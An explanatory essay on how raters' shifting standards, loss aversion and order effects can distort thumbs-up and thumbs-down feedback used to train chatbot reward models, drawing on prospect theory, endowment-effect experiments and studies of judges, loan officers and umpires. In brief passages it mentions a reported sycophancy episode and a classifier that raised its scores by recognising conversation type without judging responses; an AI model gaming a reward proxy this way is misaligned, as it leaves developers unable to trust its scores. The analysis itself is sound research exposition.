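# How raters' shifting reference points distort thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for AI alignment

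## How a thumbs click becomes a training signal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on a vast body of writing to produce text. This training makes a model fluent but does little to steer it towards the answers people want, so developers add a second stage, in which they adjust the model using human feedback. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer are a cheap source of this feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's book on this second stage, lists a good-or-bad verdict on a single response among the most common ways to collect feedback on models in public use.

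Binary feedback rates a single response with one of two values, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rater is anyone whose judgment developers use as feedback, whether a paid annotator (often a crowdworker hired online) or an ordinary user. Raters may judge an answer against what they expected, the answer they saw just before, or a standard they have grown used to. This basis for comparison is the rater's reference point. If it shifts, the same answer can get a thumbs-up in March and a thumbs-down in September. Developers usually assume that a click measures how good the answer was, so they train on both clicks as though they measured the same thing.

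### From the button to the model

When a user clicks, the company keeps more than the click. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. OpenAI may train on the conversation attached to a click even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The record therefore includes what the rater saw in that conversation, but at least in Anthropic's case it leaves out the weeks of earlier use that may have set the rater's standard.

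*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the path for Meta's assistant. The signal was the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji, but a thumbs-up can be processed the same way. When a user presses on a response and picks the heart, the log entry for that response becomes a 1. Every response without a heart gets a 0. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so nearly all the zeros come from users not reacting. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formalises a positive signal as requiring both a favourable opinion and a decision to act on it, so a missing click may only mean that the user did not bother. A thumbs-down button helps by giving disapproval its own label, but people who press neither button are still absent from the data.

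Han and colleagues built a set of one million examples from these logs, raising the share of hearts to 10%. Each example held up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response and the label. They then trained a reward model, which is a model trained on human ratings to score responses. They used a small language model and replaced its output layer with a classifier that estimates the probability p that a response will get a heart. The training penalty, called cross-entropy, is −log p when the response got a heart and −log(1 − p) when it did not. For a response that got a heart, a forecast of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a forecast of 0.1 gives 2.30. The total penalty is lowest when the forecasts match the frequency of hearts among similar examples, so the reward model learns to predict a click rate, which need not measure quality.

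The last step changes the chatbot itself. Engineers call the language model a policy here because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers have the model write responses to a prompt, score them, and update the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. It also reports that the company had added thumbs data to its reward signals. Han and colleagues sampled four responses at a time and trained on the one they selected by score, for about 10,000 steps. They used separate reward models for hearts, helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline.

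A policy that chases the score alone may drift into strange text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from where training began. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the standard objective as

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from which training starts. The name is unlucky. A reference model is a piece of software and has nothing to do with a rater's reference point, which is a standard in somebody's head.

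Clicks sometimes steer the policy less directly, even within Meta. For the company's social chat characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026, *CharacterFlywheel*) trained a thumbs-up classifier as well as a reward model based on annotators' comparisons. They used the thumbs scores only to help choose examples for further training, and the main reward came from the comparisons.

Some methods skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, relies on the fact that the best policy under the objective above has a known formula, so a response's reward can be calculated from the policy itself. This implied reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become than it was under the reference model. Training adjusts the policy directly until the implied rewards fit the human choices. DPO needs pairs of responses, but KTO, which borrows from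 the psychology of gains and losses, works from single good-or-bad labels. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) also proposes a method that uses single labels. It models the chance of a thumbs-up as a logistic function of the implied reward minus a shift δ, set halfway between the average reward of the thumbs-up examples and that of the thumbs-down examples. Because δ is a single running value for the whole dataset, it does not follow an individual rater whose standard rises during an afternoon.

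### The acceptance threshold

A small model makes the worry about moving standards exact. Let q be the quality that a rater perceives in a response, and let r be the rater's acceptance threshold, the quality a response must reach to get a thumbs-up. The threshold is the form a reference point takes in a one-bit rating. Then

P(thumbs-up) = σ(q − r), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when q equals the threshold r, 73% when q is one unit above r, and 88% when q is two units above. It gives 27% when q is one unit below r and 12% when q is two units below.

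Suppose a summary of a rental contract has perceived quality q = 2, and a rater who is new to chatbots and half expects nonsense has a threshold of r = 1. The chance of a thumbs-up is σ(1), or 73%. After some months with a better chatbot, the rater's threshold has risen to 3, and the chance of a thumbs-up for the same summary is σ(−1), or 27%, even though q hasn't changed. A drop in quality from 2 to 0 with the threshold fixed at 1 would also have lowered the chance to 27%. Because the chance depends only on the difference q − r, we can't tell from thumbs alone, however many we collect, whether the answer got worse or the rater got stricter.

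Since the 1960s, psychologists have used models of this form, called Rasch models, to separate a test's difficulty from the test-takers' ability. *VetScore* (2026) applies one to annotators' judgments of the potential harm in claims about veterinary medicine, and places each claim's harm and each annotator's severity on one scale. With two answer categories, its formula reduces to the one above. Raters do differ in this way. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gave each of 1,394 people in a public dataset of 0-to-100 scores their own baseline and slope, which reduced the error in predicting their other scores by 8.6% compared with a single shared scale.

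A fixed difference between people is easy to correct with one adjustment per person. Correction is harder when the threshold moves within one person or between kinds of conversation. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, and that a classifier could exploit this by recognising the type without judging the response. We cannot tell from the ratios whether users enjoyed one type more or were less demanding in it.

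Expectation, recent experience and habit are likely causes of shifts in a person's r. An order effect is any influence of earlier items on the rating of the present one. In a contrast effect, a good item makes the next one look worse, or a bad item makes it look better. In the threshold model, a brilliant answer raises r, so a decent answer after it is less likely to get a thumbs-up. An assimilation effect pulls a rating toward the previous item's rating, so one thumbs-up makes another more likely. The two effects can occur together and partly cancel, so a run of ratings with no visible order effect is weak evidence that raters ignore earlier items.

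Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a shortfall from the reference point more heavily than an equal gain above it. The plain threshold model leaves this out because its curve σ is symmetrical around r. A loss-averse rater would react more sharply just below the threshold than just above it, and might also be quicker to press thumbs-down after a disappointment than thumbs-up after a pleasant surprise.

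### Why the threshold cancels in a comparison

A thumbs click is an absolute judgment, a verdict on whether a response is good enough. The main alternative is a comparative judgment, a verdict on which of two responses seen together is better. Suppose a rater sees answers A and B side by side. Whatever the threshold is at that moment, it is the same for both. A clears it by q_A − r and B by q_B − r, and when the rater weighs one against the other,

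(q_A − r) − (q_B − r) = q_A − q_B.

The threshold drops out, so the chance that the rater picks A is σ(q_A − q_B). This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that most reward models for comparisons still use. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lays out, the same formula follows if each response has a fixed utility, each utility picks up independent random noise of a certain shape, and the rater picks the response with the larger total. Here are the numbers for an answer A of quality 2 and an answer B of quality 1.

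| Threshold r | A gets a thumbs-up | B gets a thumbs-up | Rater picks A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 73% |

Within each row, A also gets a higher approval rate than B, so a shifting threshold doesn't change the ranking as long as raters judge both answers against the same threshold. But mixing rows can reverse the ranking. If lenient raters see B (r = 0) and demanding raters see A (r = 3), B gets 73% approval and A gets 27%, so a reward model trained on those clicks will score the worse answer higher.

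Loss aversion slightly complicates the cancellation. If shortfalls count double, the felt gap between A and B is still 1 at r = 0 but becomes 2 at r = 3, which raises the chance of picking A from 73% to 88%. A still ranks above B, but the size of the margin now depends on r.

Comparisons get this protection by giving up the zero point. Adding the same amount to both scores for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choice, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. Any choice of zero is a convention; *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes all scores sum to zero. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to find hard prompts by looking for low average scores. Longer conversations scored systematically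 lower, and role-play and romance ended up over-represented fourfold. A comparison also can't establish that the winner is good, since, as Lambert points out, the "chosen" answer in a dataset is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. A thumbs-down does contain some information about whether an answer is good, but that information is mixed with the effect of the rater's threshold.

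People also seem to be more consistent when they compare. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work at three quality levels, which the researchers had created by varying the prompt. Rankings built from the lawyers' side-by-side choices correlated at 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings from their scores against detailed checklists correlated at 0.150. The advantage was smaller at the level of individual judgments, with 67% in the intended direction for side-by-side choices and 54% for checklist scores. Scoring against a checklist also differs from giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the result applies to one-bit ratings only by analogy. An older example from image research is closer to the problem of a shifting standard. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes a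 well-known dataset whose quality scores were gathered in seven sessions, each limited to a single type of distortion. The sessions produced different scales, and the researchers had to run eight further experiments to align them.

Comparisons don't necessarily show preferences more accurately than ratings do. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for the same answers and found that they disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Some of these disagreements arose because annotators gave two answers equal scores but preferred one when they saw them side by side. But the annotators also attended to different things. For some pairs, they gave the denser answer a higher rating and then preferred the more accurate one when they saw the two together. That would be a change in q, which the threshold model does not cover. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also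 describes a bias in comparisons towards longer answers and towards a particular position on the screen. Comparing from memory works differently from comparing on screen. In the single-response part of *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers rarely changed their score within a session, but when the researchers asked them to compare each response with the previous one, 70% of the verdicts favoured the current one.

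### Three readings of an inconsistent label

A moving threshold is one of at least three possible explanations for why raters contradict themselves, and the raw counts may not be enough to tell them apart. For example, three raters could each see an answer of quality 2 a hundred times and each give it about fifty thumbs-up, but for different reasons.

The first rater has a stable preference with random error. The answer falls exactly at her threshold, which is always 2, so small lapses of attention decide her click. The second rater has a real preference but judges the answer against a shifting standard. Half the time his threshold is 0 and he approves with 88% probability, and the other half it is 4 and he approves with 12% probability. The third rater has no preference and presses whichever button is nearer.

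More of the same clicks will not distinguish the three raters, but other tests might. One is to improve the answer to quality 4, which raises the first rater's approval to 88% and the second's to 74% but leaves the third's at 50%. Another is to repeat the original answer soon after the first showing, before the second rater's threshold has had time to move. If nobody remembers their earlier click, the second rater then contradicts himself only about 21% of the time, while the other two still do so half the time.

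Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a similar line for AI feedback in general. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where a 1964 study found that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They place "constructed" preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations are salient, between non-attitudes and genuine preferences. This category includes more than a moving threshold, because the weight a rater gives to tone or accuracy may also shift, changing q as well as r. They accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be defensible. They also think that many judgments of clear quality differences rest on stable preferences, and that the doubtful cases are concentrated in value-laden or ambiguous questions.

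Collecting more clicks is enough to correct for the first rater's errors, because they are random and average out. Averaging works for the second rater only if his strict and lenient moods fall evenly across the responses being scored. If he tends to be strict when a particular kind of answer comes up, or after a particular model has raised his expectations, more clicks will only make the developer more confident in a wrong approval rate. The third rater's clicks add no information, and including them pulls every approval rate towards one half.

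## Laboratory experiments on reference points and loss aversion

Economists and psychologists have studied reference points for decades, mostly by offering people gambles, mugs and bars of chocolate. Much of this work builds on prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and pay less attention to the total wealth it leaves them with. The acceptance threshold applies the same idea to answers. Unlike the threshold, prospect theory also describes how strongly people feel a gain or a loss of a given size.

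### The value function and how its numbers came about

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the felt value v of a change x from the reference point as

v(x) = x^0.88 when x is zero or more,

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 when x is below zero.

The exponent 0.88 sets the curvature. A gain of $100 has a felt value of about 58 and a gain of $200 about 106, so each extra dollar matters slightly less the further we are from the reference point. The multiplier 2.25, usually written λ, represents loss aversion. A loss of $100 has a felt value of about −129, more than double the equal gain in size. The full theory also adjusts for how people misjudge probabilities, which we can leave aside because a rater looking at a finished answer faces no stated odds. Ethayarajh and colleagues borrowed the shape of this curve for KTO.

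Both numbers are medians from a small experiment. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford and paid each a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, next to a list of sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each amount, and the researchers took the gamble's cash value from the point where the student switched from one to the other. No choice affected the students' pay. The researchers defended this by saying that, in their experience, people paid by results chose much as people paid a flat fee did.

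Most of the gambles (56) involved only gains or only losses. These can't be used to measure loss aversion, because λ multiplies every term in a choice between losses and so cancels. The evidence for loss aversion came from eight other problems. In four of them, the students said how large a prize would make them accept a coin-flip gamble with a possible loss. The median answers were $61 against a loss of $25, $101 against $50, $202 against $100 and $280 against $150, roughly double the loss each time.

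Another pair of problems shows that the doubling is related to whether outcomes fall below zero. Students first compared a coin flip between losing $20 and winning $50 with a riskier one in which the loss was $50. The median student wanted the prize to be $62 larger to make up for the extra $30 loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every fixed amount, so that nobody could lose anything. The worse outcome was again $30 lower ($20 instead of $50), but now a prize $29 larger was enough. A person who cared only about final amounts would have little reason to treat such similar trade-offs so differently.

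The exact figure of 2.25 is less reliable than the overall pattern of loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the whole model to each student separately and then took the median of each parameter. With those medians, the value function implies that a student would need a prize of about $250 to offset a loss of $100, but the median student asked for $202. Individual answers were also noisy. When students valued six of the gambles again in another session, the two sets of valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average.

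### Mugs

Choices between gambles reflect attitudes to risk as well as attitudes to loss. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, looked for loss aversion in ordinary trade, where people know what they are getting. They gave a coffee mug, on sale for $6 at the campus shop, to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell. Owners stated the prices at which they would sell, and the others the prices at which they would buy. Because chance had decided who got a mug, the two groups should have valued the mugs alike on average, and about half the mugs should have changed hands.

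In Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's mug-trading experiment, only about a fifth of the predicted trades took place. The median selling price was more than twice the median buying price, and the gap did not close over four rounds of trading. The researchers call this the endowment effect and attribute it to loss aversion, since owners treat giving up a mug as a loss while buyers treat getting one as a gain.

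The researchers had anticipated the objection that the students were confused or were haggling out of habit, so they had the same students trade tokens under the same rules before trading mugs. Each token had a cash value printed on its owner's form, which left no reason to grow attached to it, and the number of trades matched the prediction. Across the first four experiments, token markets produced 91% of the predicted trades, while markets for mugs, pens and folding binoculars produced 31%. In a fifth experiment, with 59 students, the researchers drew the price at random so that nobody could influence it by bluffing. The median seller still asked for $5.75, and the median buyer offered $2.25.

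The version most relevant here added a third group. The researchers gave mugs to some of 77 students (the sellers), invited others to buy, and asked the rest (the choosers) to pick between a mug and various sums of money. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or the cash. But the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. In a repeat with 117 students, the medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers. Assuming the students reported their values honestly, a few minutes of ownership changed what the mug was worth to them. A reference point may therefore move quickly, which matters if one good answer can raise a rater's standard for the next.

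Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler thought the gap between buying and selling prices had more to do with participants' confusion than with loss aversion. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), they combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately. They kept participants anonymous, used a pricing method that rewards honest answers, and trained people thoroughly in that method before asking about mugs. With these precautions in place, the gap disappeared. In a reply to critics, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010), they describe the gap for goods like mugs as something an experimenter can turn on and off through the procedure.

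Replications have had mixed results. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) again found no gap for mugs under the Plott–Zeiler procedure, but they found a lasting gap for lottery tickets and pointed out that the original study had one too. Plott and Zeiler answered that the lotteries were only practice rounds, held without prior training, and that many of the valuations in them made no sense. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to eliminate the gap for mugs, which persisted even among participants who had never made a plainly irrational choice in the practice lotteries. This result counts against the idea that misunderstanding is the main cause, though it does not show that loss aversion is.

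Other evidence also casts doubt on loss aversion as the cause of the gap. If loss aversion caused it, the people with the strongest loss aversion in gambles should also show the widest gaps, but Chapman, Dean and colleagues found no such relationship. David Gal, a marketing researcher, got the standard result when he ran a mug experiment as a graduate student in 2003. He recalls in Social Science Space's *Case Re-opened*, an article on the loss aversion debate, that his participants mostly didn't care about the mugs. He began to suspect inertia, because people who care little about owning or buying something find it easiest to leave things as they are. Zeiler (2018), in *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?*, reviewed more than 150 published studies and concluded that no theory yet deserved to be called the leading explanation. She is a party to the dispute, and she notes that an earlier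 review by Ericson and Fuster still considered loss aversion the leading explanation.

### What sets the reference point

Ownership alone can't determine people's reference points, although it is supposed to in the mug experiments. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler themselves expected no endowment effect for goods held for resale, and a shopkeeper plainly does not feel each sale as a loss.

In 2006, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed an explanation in which the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen. The shopkeeper expected to sell the stock, so selling it is not a loss, whereas a student who has just received a mug probably expected to take it home and so loses something by giving it up. For a chatbot, the acceptance threshold r would be the quality the user expected before reading the answer.

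In 2011, Johannes Abeler and colleagues tested whether people's expectations act as reference points. Participants did a deliberately dull job, counting zeros in tables of digits for a small payment per table, and could stop whenever they liked. They knew that chance would then decide whether they received their earnings or a fixed sum, which was €3 for some and €7 for others. The size of the fixed sum did not change the pay for finishing another table, so under standard economic theory it should not have affected effort. But people with the €7 sum worked longer, and a cluster of people stopped just when their earnings matched the fixed sum. This makes sense if they expected to get one amount or the other and wanted to avoid the disappointment of receiving the smaller one.

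Ori Heffetz and John List got a different result in 2014, when they returned to the endowment effect and varied how likely people were to keep an item they had been assigned. If expectations set the reference point, someone who is almost sure to keep an item should be more reluctant to swap it than someone who will probably have to give it up. Being assigned an item affected people's choices, but the odds of keeping it hardly did.

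Each of these experiments tests one candidate reference point. In 2020, Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu compared several, using gambles worth up to a week's salary and a statistical model that estimated which rule best explained each person's choices. The two most common reference points were the status quo and a security level, the best amount a person could guarantee by choosing cautiously. Suppose one gamble pays $10 or $90 and another pays $40 or $50. The second guarantees $40, so anything above $40 would count as a gain and anything below as a loss. There was little evidence that people used their expectations as the reference point.

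How these findings apply to ratings is unclear. A user who reads a single answer isn't choosing among gambles, so the security level has no obvious counterpart. The status quo might be the answer the user could have found without the chatbot, or the chatbot they normally use. Habit and expectation also tend to coincide in everyday use, because people expect what they usually get. The laboratory evidence doesn't rule out expectation as an explanation for a moving threshold, but it doesn't justify making it the default. Abeler's participants had precise expectations about money they had to work for, and Heffetz and List changed expectations about an object already in front of participants.

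### The dispute over loss aversion

Researchers have long used a λ of 2.25 as though it were a constant. To test whether the wider literature supports that value, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 papers. The median was 1.69 and the mean 1.97, and 94% of the estimates were above 1, the value at which losses and gains weigh the same. The published version, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), reports a mean of 1.955 after allowing for the uncertainty of each estimate, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Brown and colleagues excluded mug experiments because most were not designed to estimate λ.

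Gal and Rucker (2017) argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that scientists have held on to the idea of loss aversion despite contrary evidence. They reviewed the studies and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. Simonson and Kivetz (2018) replied in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth* that this conclusion was overstated, although they thought the broader message was worthwhile.

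In a 2015 experiment that supports the critics, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart asked people to accept or reject coin-flip gambles and changed only the ranges of possible gains and losses. When gains went up to $40 and losses only to $20, a common arrangement in such studies, people looked loss averse. The loss aversion disappeared when the two ranges were equal, and it reversed when losses went up to $40 and gains only to $20.

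Walasek and Stewart's explanation is that people judge an amount by its rank among the other amounts they have seen. In the first version, a $20 loss is the largest loss but a $20 gain is only middling, so the loss seems larger. On this account, people can appear loss-averse without any lasting tendency to weigh losses more heavily. The finding weakens the case for loss aversion, but raters' standards could shift even without it. If the amounts on offer in an experiment can change how large $20 seems, the answers a rater has just read could change how good the next one seems.

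Pooling hundreds of estimates can't remove a bias that most of the experiments share. A stricter 2018 meta-analysis, which Walasek co-authored, re-estimated λ from the raw data of published gambling experiments, using the same method for each. Brown and colleagues report that its average was 1.31, from 19 estimates. They also cite a base estimate of 1.49 from a meta-analysis of consumers' brand choices, which are arguably closer to chatbot ratings than gambles are.

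Results also depend on who takes part. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a coin flip between winning $10 and losing $12. A loss-averse person should refuse this bet, and even someone who weighs gains and losses equally has no reason to accept it. Yet 60% accepted, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Experts asked to predict the results were nearly right about the students but expected only 30% of the public to accept. A general taste for gambling does not explain the result, since only 39% of the public preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90.

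Chapman and colleagues used a longer series of questions that adapted to each person's answers, and classed about half of the American public as loss tolerant, meaning their λ was below 1. Among students, the proportion was 16% to 32%. Loss aversion was more common among people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability. Chapman and colleagues also point out that some earlier studies never offered a gamble with a negative expected value, so they could not have detected much loss tolerance.

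The average λ is above 1 in all of the meta-analyses, including the strictest one, so I would not conclude that loss aversion is a myth. But the typical λ for money gambles may well be nearer 1.5 than 2.25, and it depends on the range of amounts in the experiment. People also differ enough that a single λ for a group of raters would describe many of them badly.

### What loss aversion could do to a thumbs rating

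The rater in the threshold model might feel the difference q − r through the value function and press thumbs-up when v(q − r) is positive. In that case, on a single scale of quality, neither loss aversion nor the curvature of the value function can flip a label, because the function is positive for every gain and negative for every loss, whatever λ is. Multiplying a shortfall by 2.25 makes it feel worse but doesn't turn it into a gain.

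Loss aversion could still affect how often a rater errs. If random error enters when the rater reads the answer, and so blurs q itself, the previous argument holds in every case and loss aversion has no effect. If it enters afterwards, between the feeling and the click, a stronger feeling makes errors less likely. An answer one unit below the threshold would then get a thumbs-up about 10% of the time, σ(−2.25), instead of 27%. (I ignore the curvature here and below, since it changes little.) Even then, loss aversion doesn't change which label is more likely.

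Loss aversion can reverse a rating when an answer has several attributes and the rater compares each one with its own reference point. Tversky and Kahneman extended loss aversion to this kind of riskless choice in 1991. For example, a user's usual chatbot might be friendly but sometimes wrong. A new version gives an answer that is better by 1.0 in accuracy and worse by 0.6 in warmth, measured in units that the user would otherwise trade one for one. Without loss aversion, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 = +0.4, and the answer gets a thumbs-up. With a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2.25, the loss of warmth counts as 1.35, the total is −0.35, and the user is more likely to give a thumbs-down than a thumbs-up.

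The answer flips once λ passes 1.0 / 0.6, or about 1.67, which falls in the middle of the disputed range.

| Value of λ | Where it comes from | Net value | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No loss aversion | +0.40 | 60% |
| 1.31 | Re-analysis of gambling experiments | +0.21 | 55% |
| 1.49 | Meta-analysis of brand choice | +0.11 | 53% |
| 1.69 | Median in Brown and colleagues | −0.01 | 50% |
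| 1.955 | Mean in Brown and colleagues | −0.17 | 46% |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | −0.35 | 41% |

Applying σ to the net value gives the probabilities. They change less than the labels do, because raters would disagree about an answer this close to the threshold anyway. A developer who collects many clicks would see approval fall at most from 60% to 41%, for an answer that a person with no attachment to the old style would prefer.

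Side-by-side comparisons also offer less protection in this case. Suppose the new answer, A, has accuracy 3 and warmth 2.4, and the old style, B, has accuracy 2 and warmth 3. If a rater's standards are low enough that both answers count as gains on both attributes, A beats B by 0.4. If the rater is used to B, then B scores zero and A scores −0.35, so B wins. A rater who is used to A would see B as a gain of 0.6 in warmth and a loss of 1.0 in accuracy, for a score of −1.65, and would choose A. The reference point no longer cancels, so two raters with the same tastes can rank the same pair in opposite orders if they are used to different chatbots.

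All of this assumes that raters compare each attribute with their standard separately. If they instead form an overall impression of the answer and compare that with their standard, the comparison uses a single scale and no label flips. Raters probably vary in which they do. A regular user of a chatbot whose tone has turned cold may well notice the tone separately from the rest of the answer, but a crowdworker rating the fortieth answer of the day has little reason to.

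Loss aversion could also affect who gives a rating at all. Clicking takes a little effort, so suppose that users click only when their feeling, good or bad, has a strength of more than 1. Without loss aversion, an answer has to be more than 1 unit above or below the threshold to draw a click. With λ at 2.25, an answer above the threshold still has to exceed it by more than 1 unit, but an answer below it draws a click once the shortfall exceeds about 0.44 units.

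In a hypothetical group of ten users, five find an answer better than their threshold by 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, and five find it worse by the same amounts. Without loss aversion, two press thumbs-up and two press thumbs-down. With loss aversion, two still press thumbs-up but four press thumbs-down, so the approval rate among those who click drops from 50% to 33%. Every click still matches the user's judgment, so the distortion comes entirely from who stays silent. Logs from deployed chatbots could show whether real users behave this way.

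### From money and mugs to rating text

These experiments make it plausible that a rater's standard can shift, but they are very little help in estimating by how much. In particular, they give no reason to assume that the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 applies to how people rate text.

Like crowdworkers rating answers, Tversky and Kahneman's students had nothing at stake, since their choices never paid out, and they still produced the pattern. But the students were imagining dollars, and a crowdworker who marks an answer as bad doesn't lose anything, even in imagination. Losses also may not outweigh gains when the stakes are small. Fieke Harinck and colleagues found in 2007 that for small sums of money, gains outweighed losses. An ordinary user may have more at stake than a paid annotator, such as an afternoon spent on code that doesn't run, and could therefore be more sensitive to a shortfall.

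The mug results depend on ownership, and raters don't own the answers they judge. A person reading two answers from an unfamiliar model resembles the choosers, who had nothing to give up and valued the mug about as much as the buyers did. A user who has relied on one version of a chatbot for months and then finds that the company has replaced it more closely resembles the sellers. Even then the comparison is loose, because the user is judging an answer that has already arrived, whereas the sellers were deciding whether to give something up.

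Loss aversion is also hard to measure in ratings of quality, whatever the stakes. To say that a loss weighs twice as much as an equal gain, we need to know when the two are equal. A $10 gain and a $10 loss are equal in size, but quality has no such unit. If users react more strongly when an answer gets worse than when it gets better, they may be loss averse, or the drop in quality may have been larger than the improvement. A researcher could start to separate these explanations by showing the same pair of answers to people who are used to the better one and to people who are used to the worse one. The same difference would then be a loss for the first group and a gain for the second.

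## Order effects in long runs of judgments

A user's standard may change over months with one chatbot, but it could also change within minutes. When a crowdworker rates a hundred answers in one sitting, each answer may affect the rating of the next. Researchers have looked for such order effects in courts, banks, sport, dating and online labelling work, and have found them in most of these settings, but the direction varies from task to task.

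### Three ways the previous item can matter

Contrast shifts the threshold r. If a brilliant answer raises r from 1 to 1.5, the chance that a following answer of quality 2 gets a thumbs-up falls from 73% to 62%.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens out over a short run, so that after several heads a coin is due to land tails. A rater who believes that about half the answers are good may likewise expect a bad one after a good one, before reading it. The economist Matthew Rabin modelled this in 2002 as drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If the rater imagines ten answers, five of them good, the chance that the next is good falls from 50% to 44% after one good answer (four of the remaining nine) and to 38% after two (three of eight). The rater combines this expectation with how good the answer looks, so the expectation matters most when the answer is hard to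 judge. In the threshold model, r stays the same and the rater's impression of q shifts.

Assimilation works in the opposite direction. A rater may start from the last score and adjust too little, or may press the same button again when unsure.

Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both make a thumbs-down more likely after a thumbs-up, so successive ratings correlate negatively, while assimilation makes them correlate positively. But successive ratings can also correlate when order has no effect. For example, an annotator who approves nearly everything will have long runs of thumbs-up, which look like assimilation.

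Comparing each rating with the rater's own average is the obvious correction for differences in leniency, but it makes ratings seem to alternate even if the rater ignored the order. Suppose a rater approves three answers out of six. The other five ratings include two approvals if we set aside an approval, but three if we set aside a disapproval. The next rating is therefore less likely to be an approval after an approval than after a disapproval. A safer method estimates how lenient raters are without using the rating being analyzed.

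### Judges, loan officers and umpires

*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) tests whether yes-or-no decisions in three professions depend on the decision before. The first dataset covers 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 American judges. Courts assign these cases to judges at random, and each judge hears them in order of arrival, so a strong case should not make a weak one more likely to come next.

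The second came from an experiment in India, where working loan officers each reviewed six old loan applications per session. The banks had already processed these loans, so the experimenters knew which had turned out well. The third covered about 1.5 million pitches in Major League Baseball. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call a strike if the pitch passed through a zone defined in the rules, and a ball otherwise. A tracking system recorded where each pitch went.

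In all three, a yes made another yes less likely (for umpires, a strike counts as a yes).

| Decision | Which decisions | Change in the chance of a yes after a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Grant asylum | All judges | −0.5 points |
| Grant asylum | Judges who grant 20–80% of similar cases | −1.1 points |
| Grant asylum | The same judges, with both cases on one day and of the same type | −3.3 points |
| Approve a loan | Officers with no financial reason to be accurate | −8 points |
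| Approve a loan | Those among them who approve 30–70% of loans | −23 points |
| Call a strike | All umpires | −0.9 points |

The order of cases changes a smaller share of decisions than these figures suggest. If someone says yes to a fraction a of cases, and a previous yes lowers the chance of another by b, the order reverses about 2·b·a·(1 − a) of the decisions, which is never more than half of b. Without the order effect, about 1.6% of decisions would have gone the other way in the asylum sample with the 3.3-point effect, and 9% for the loan officers with the 23-point effect.

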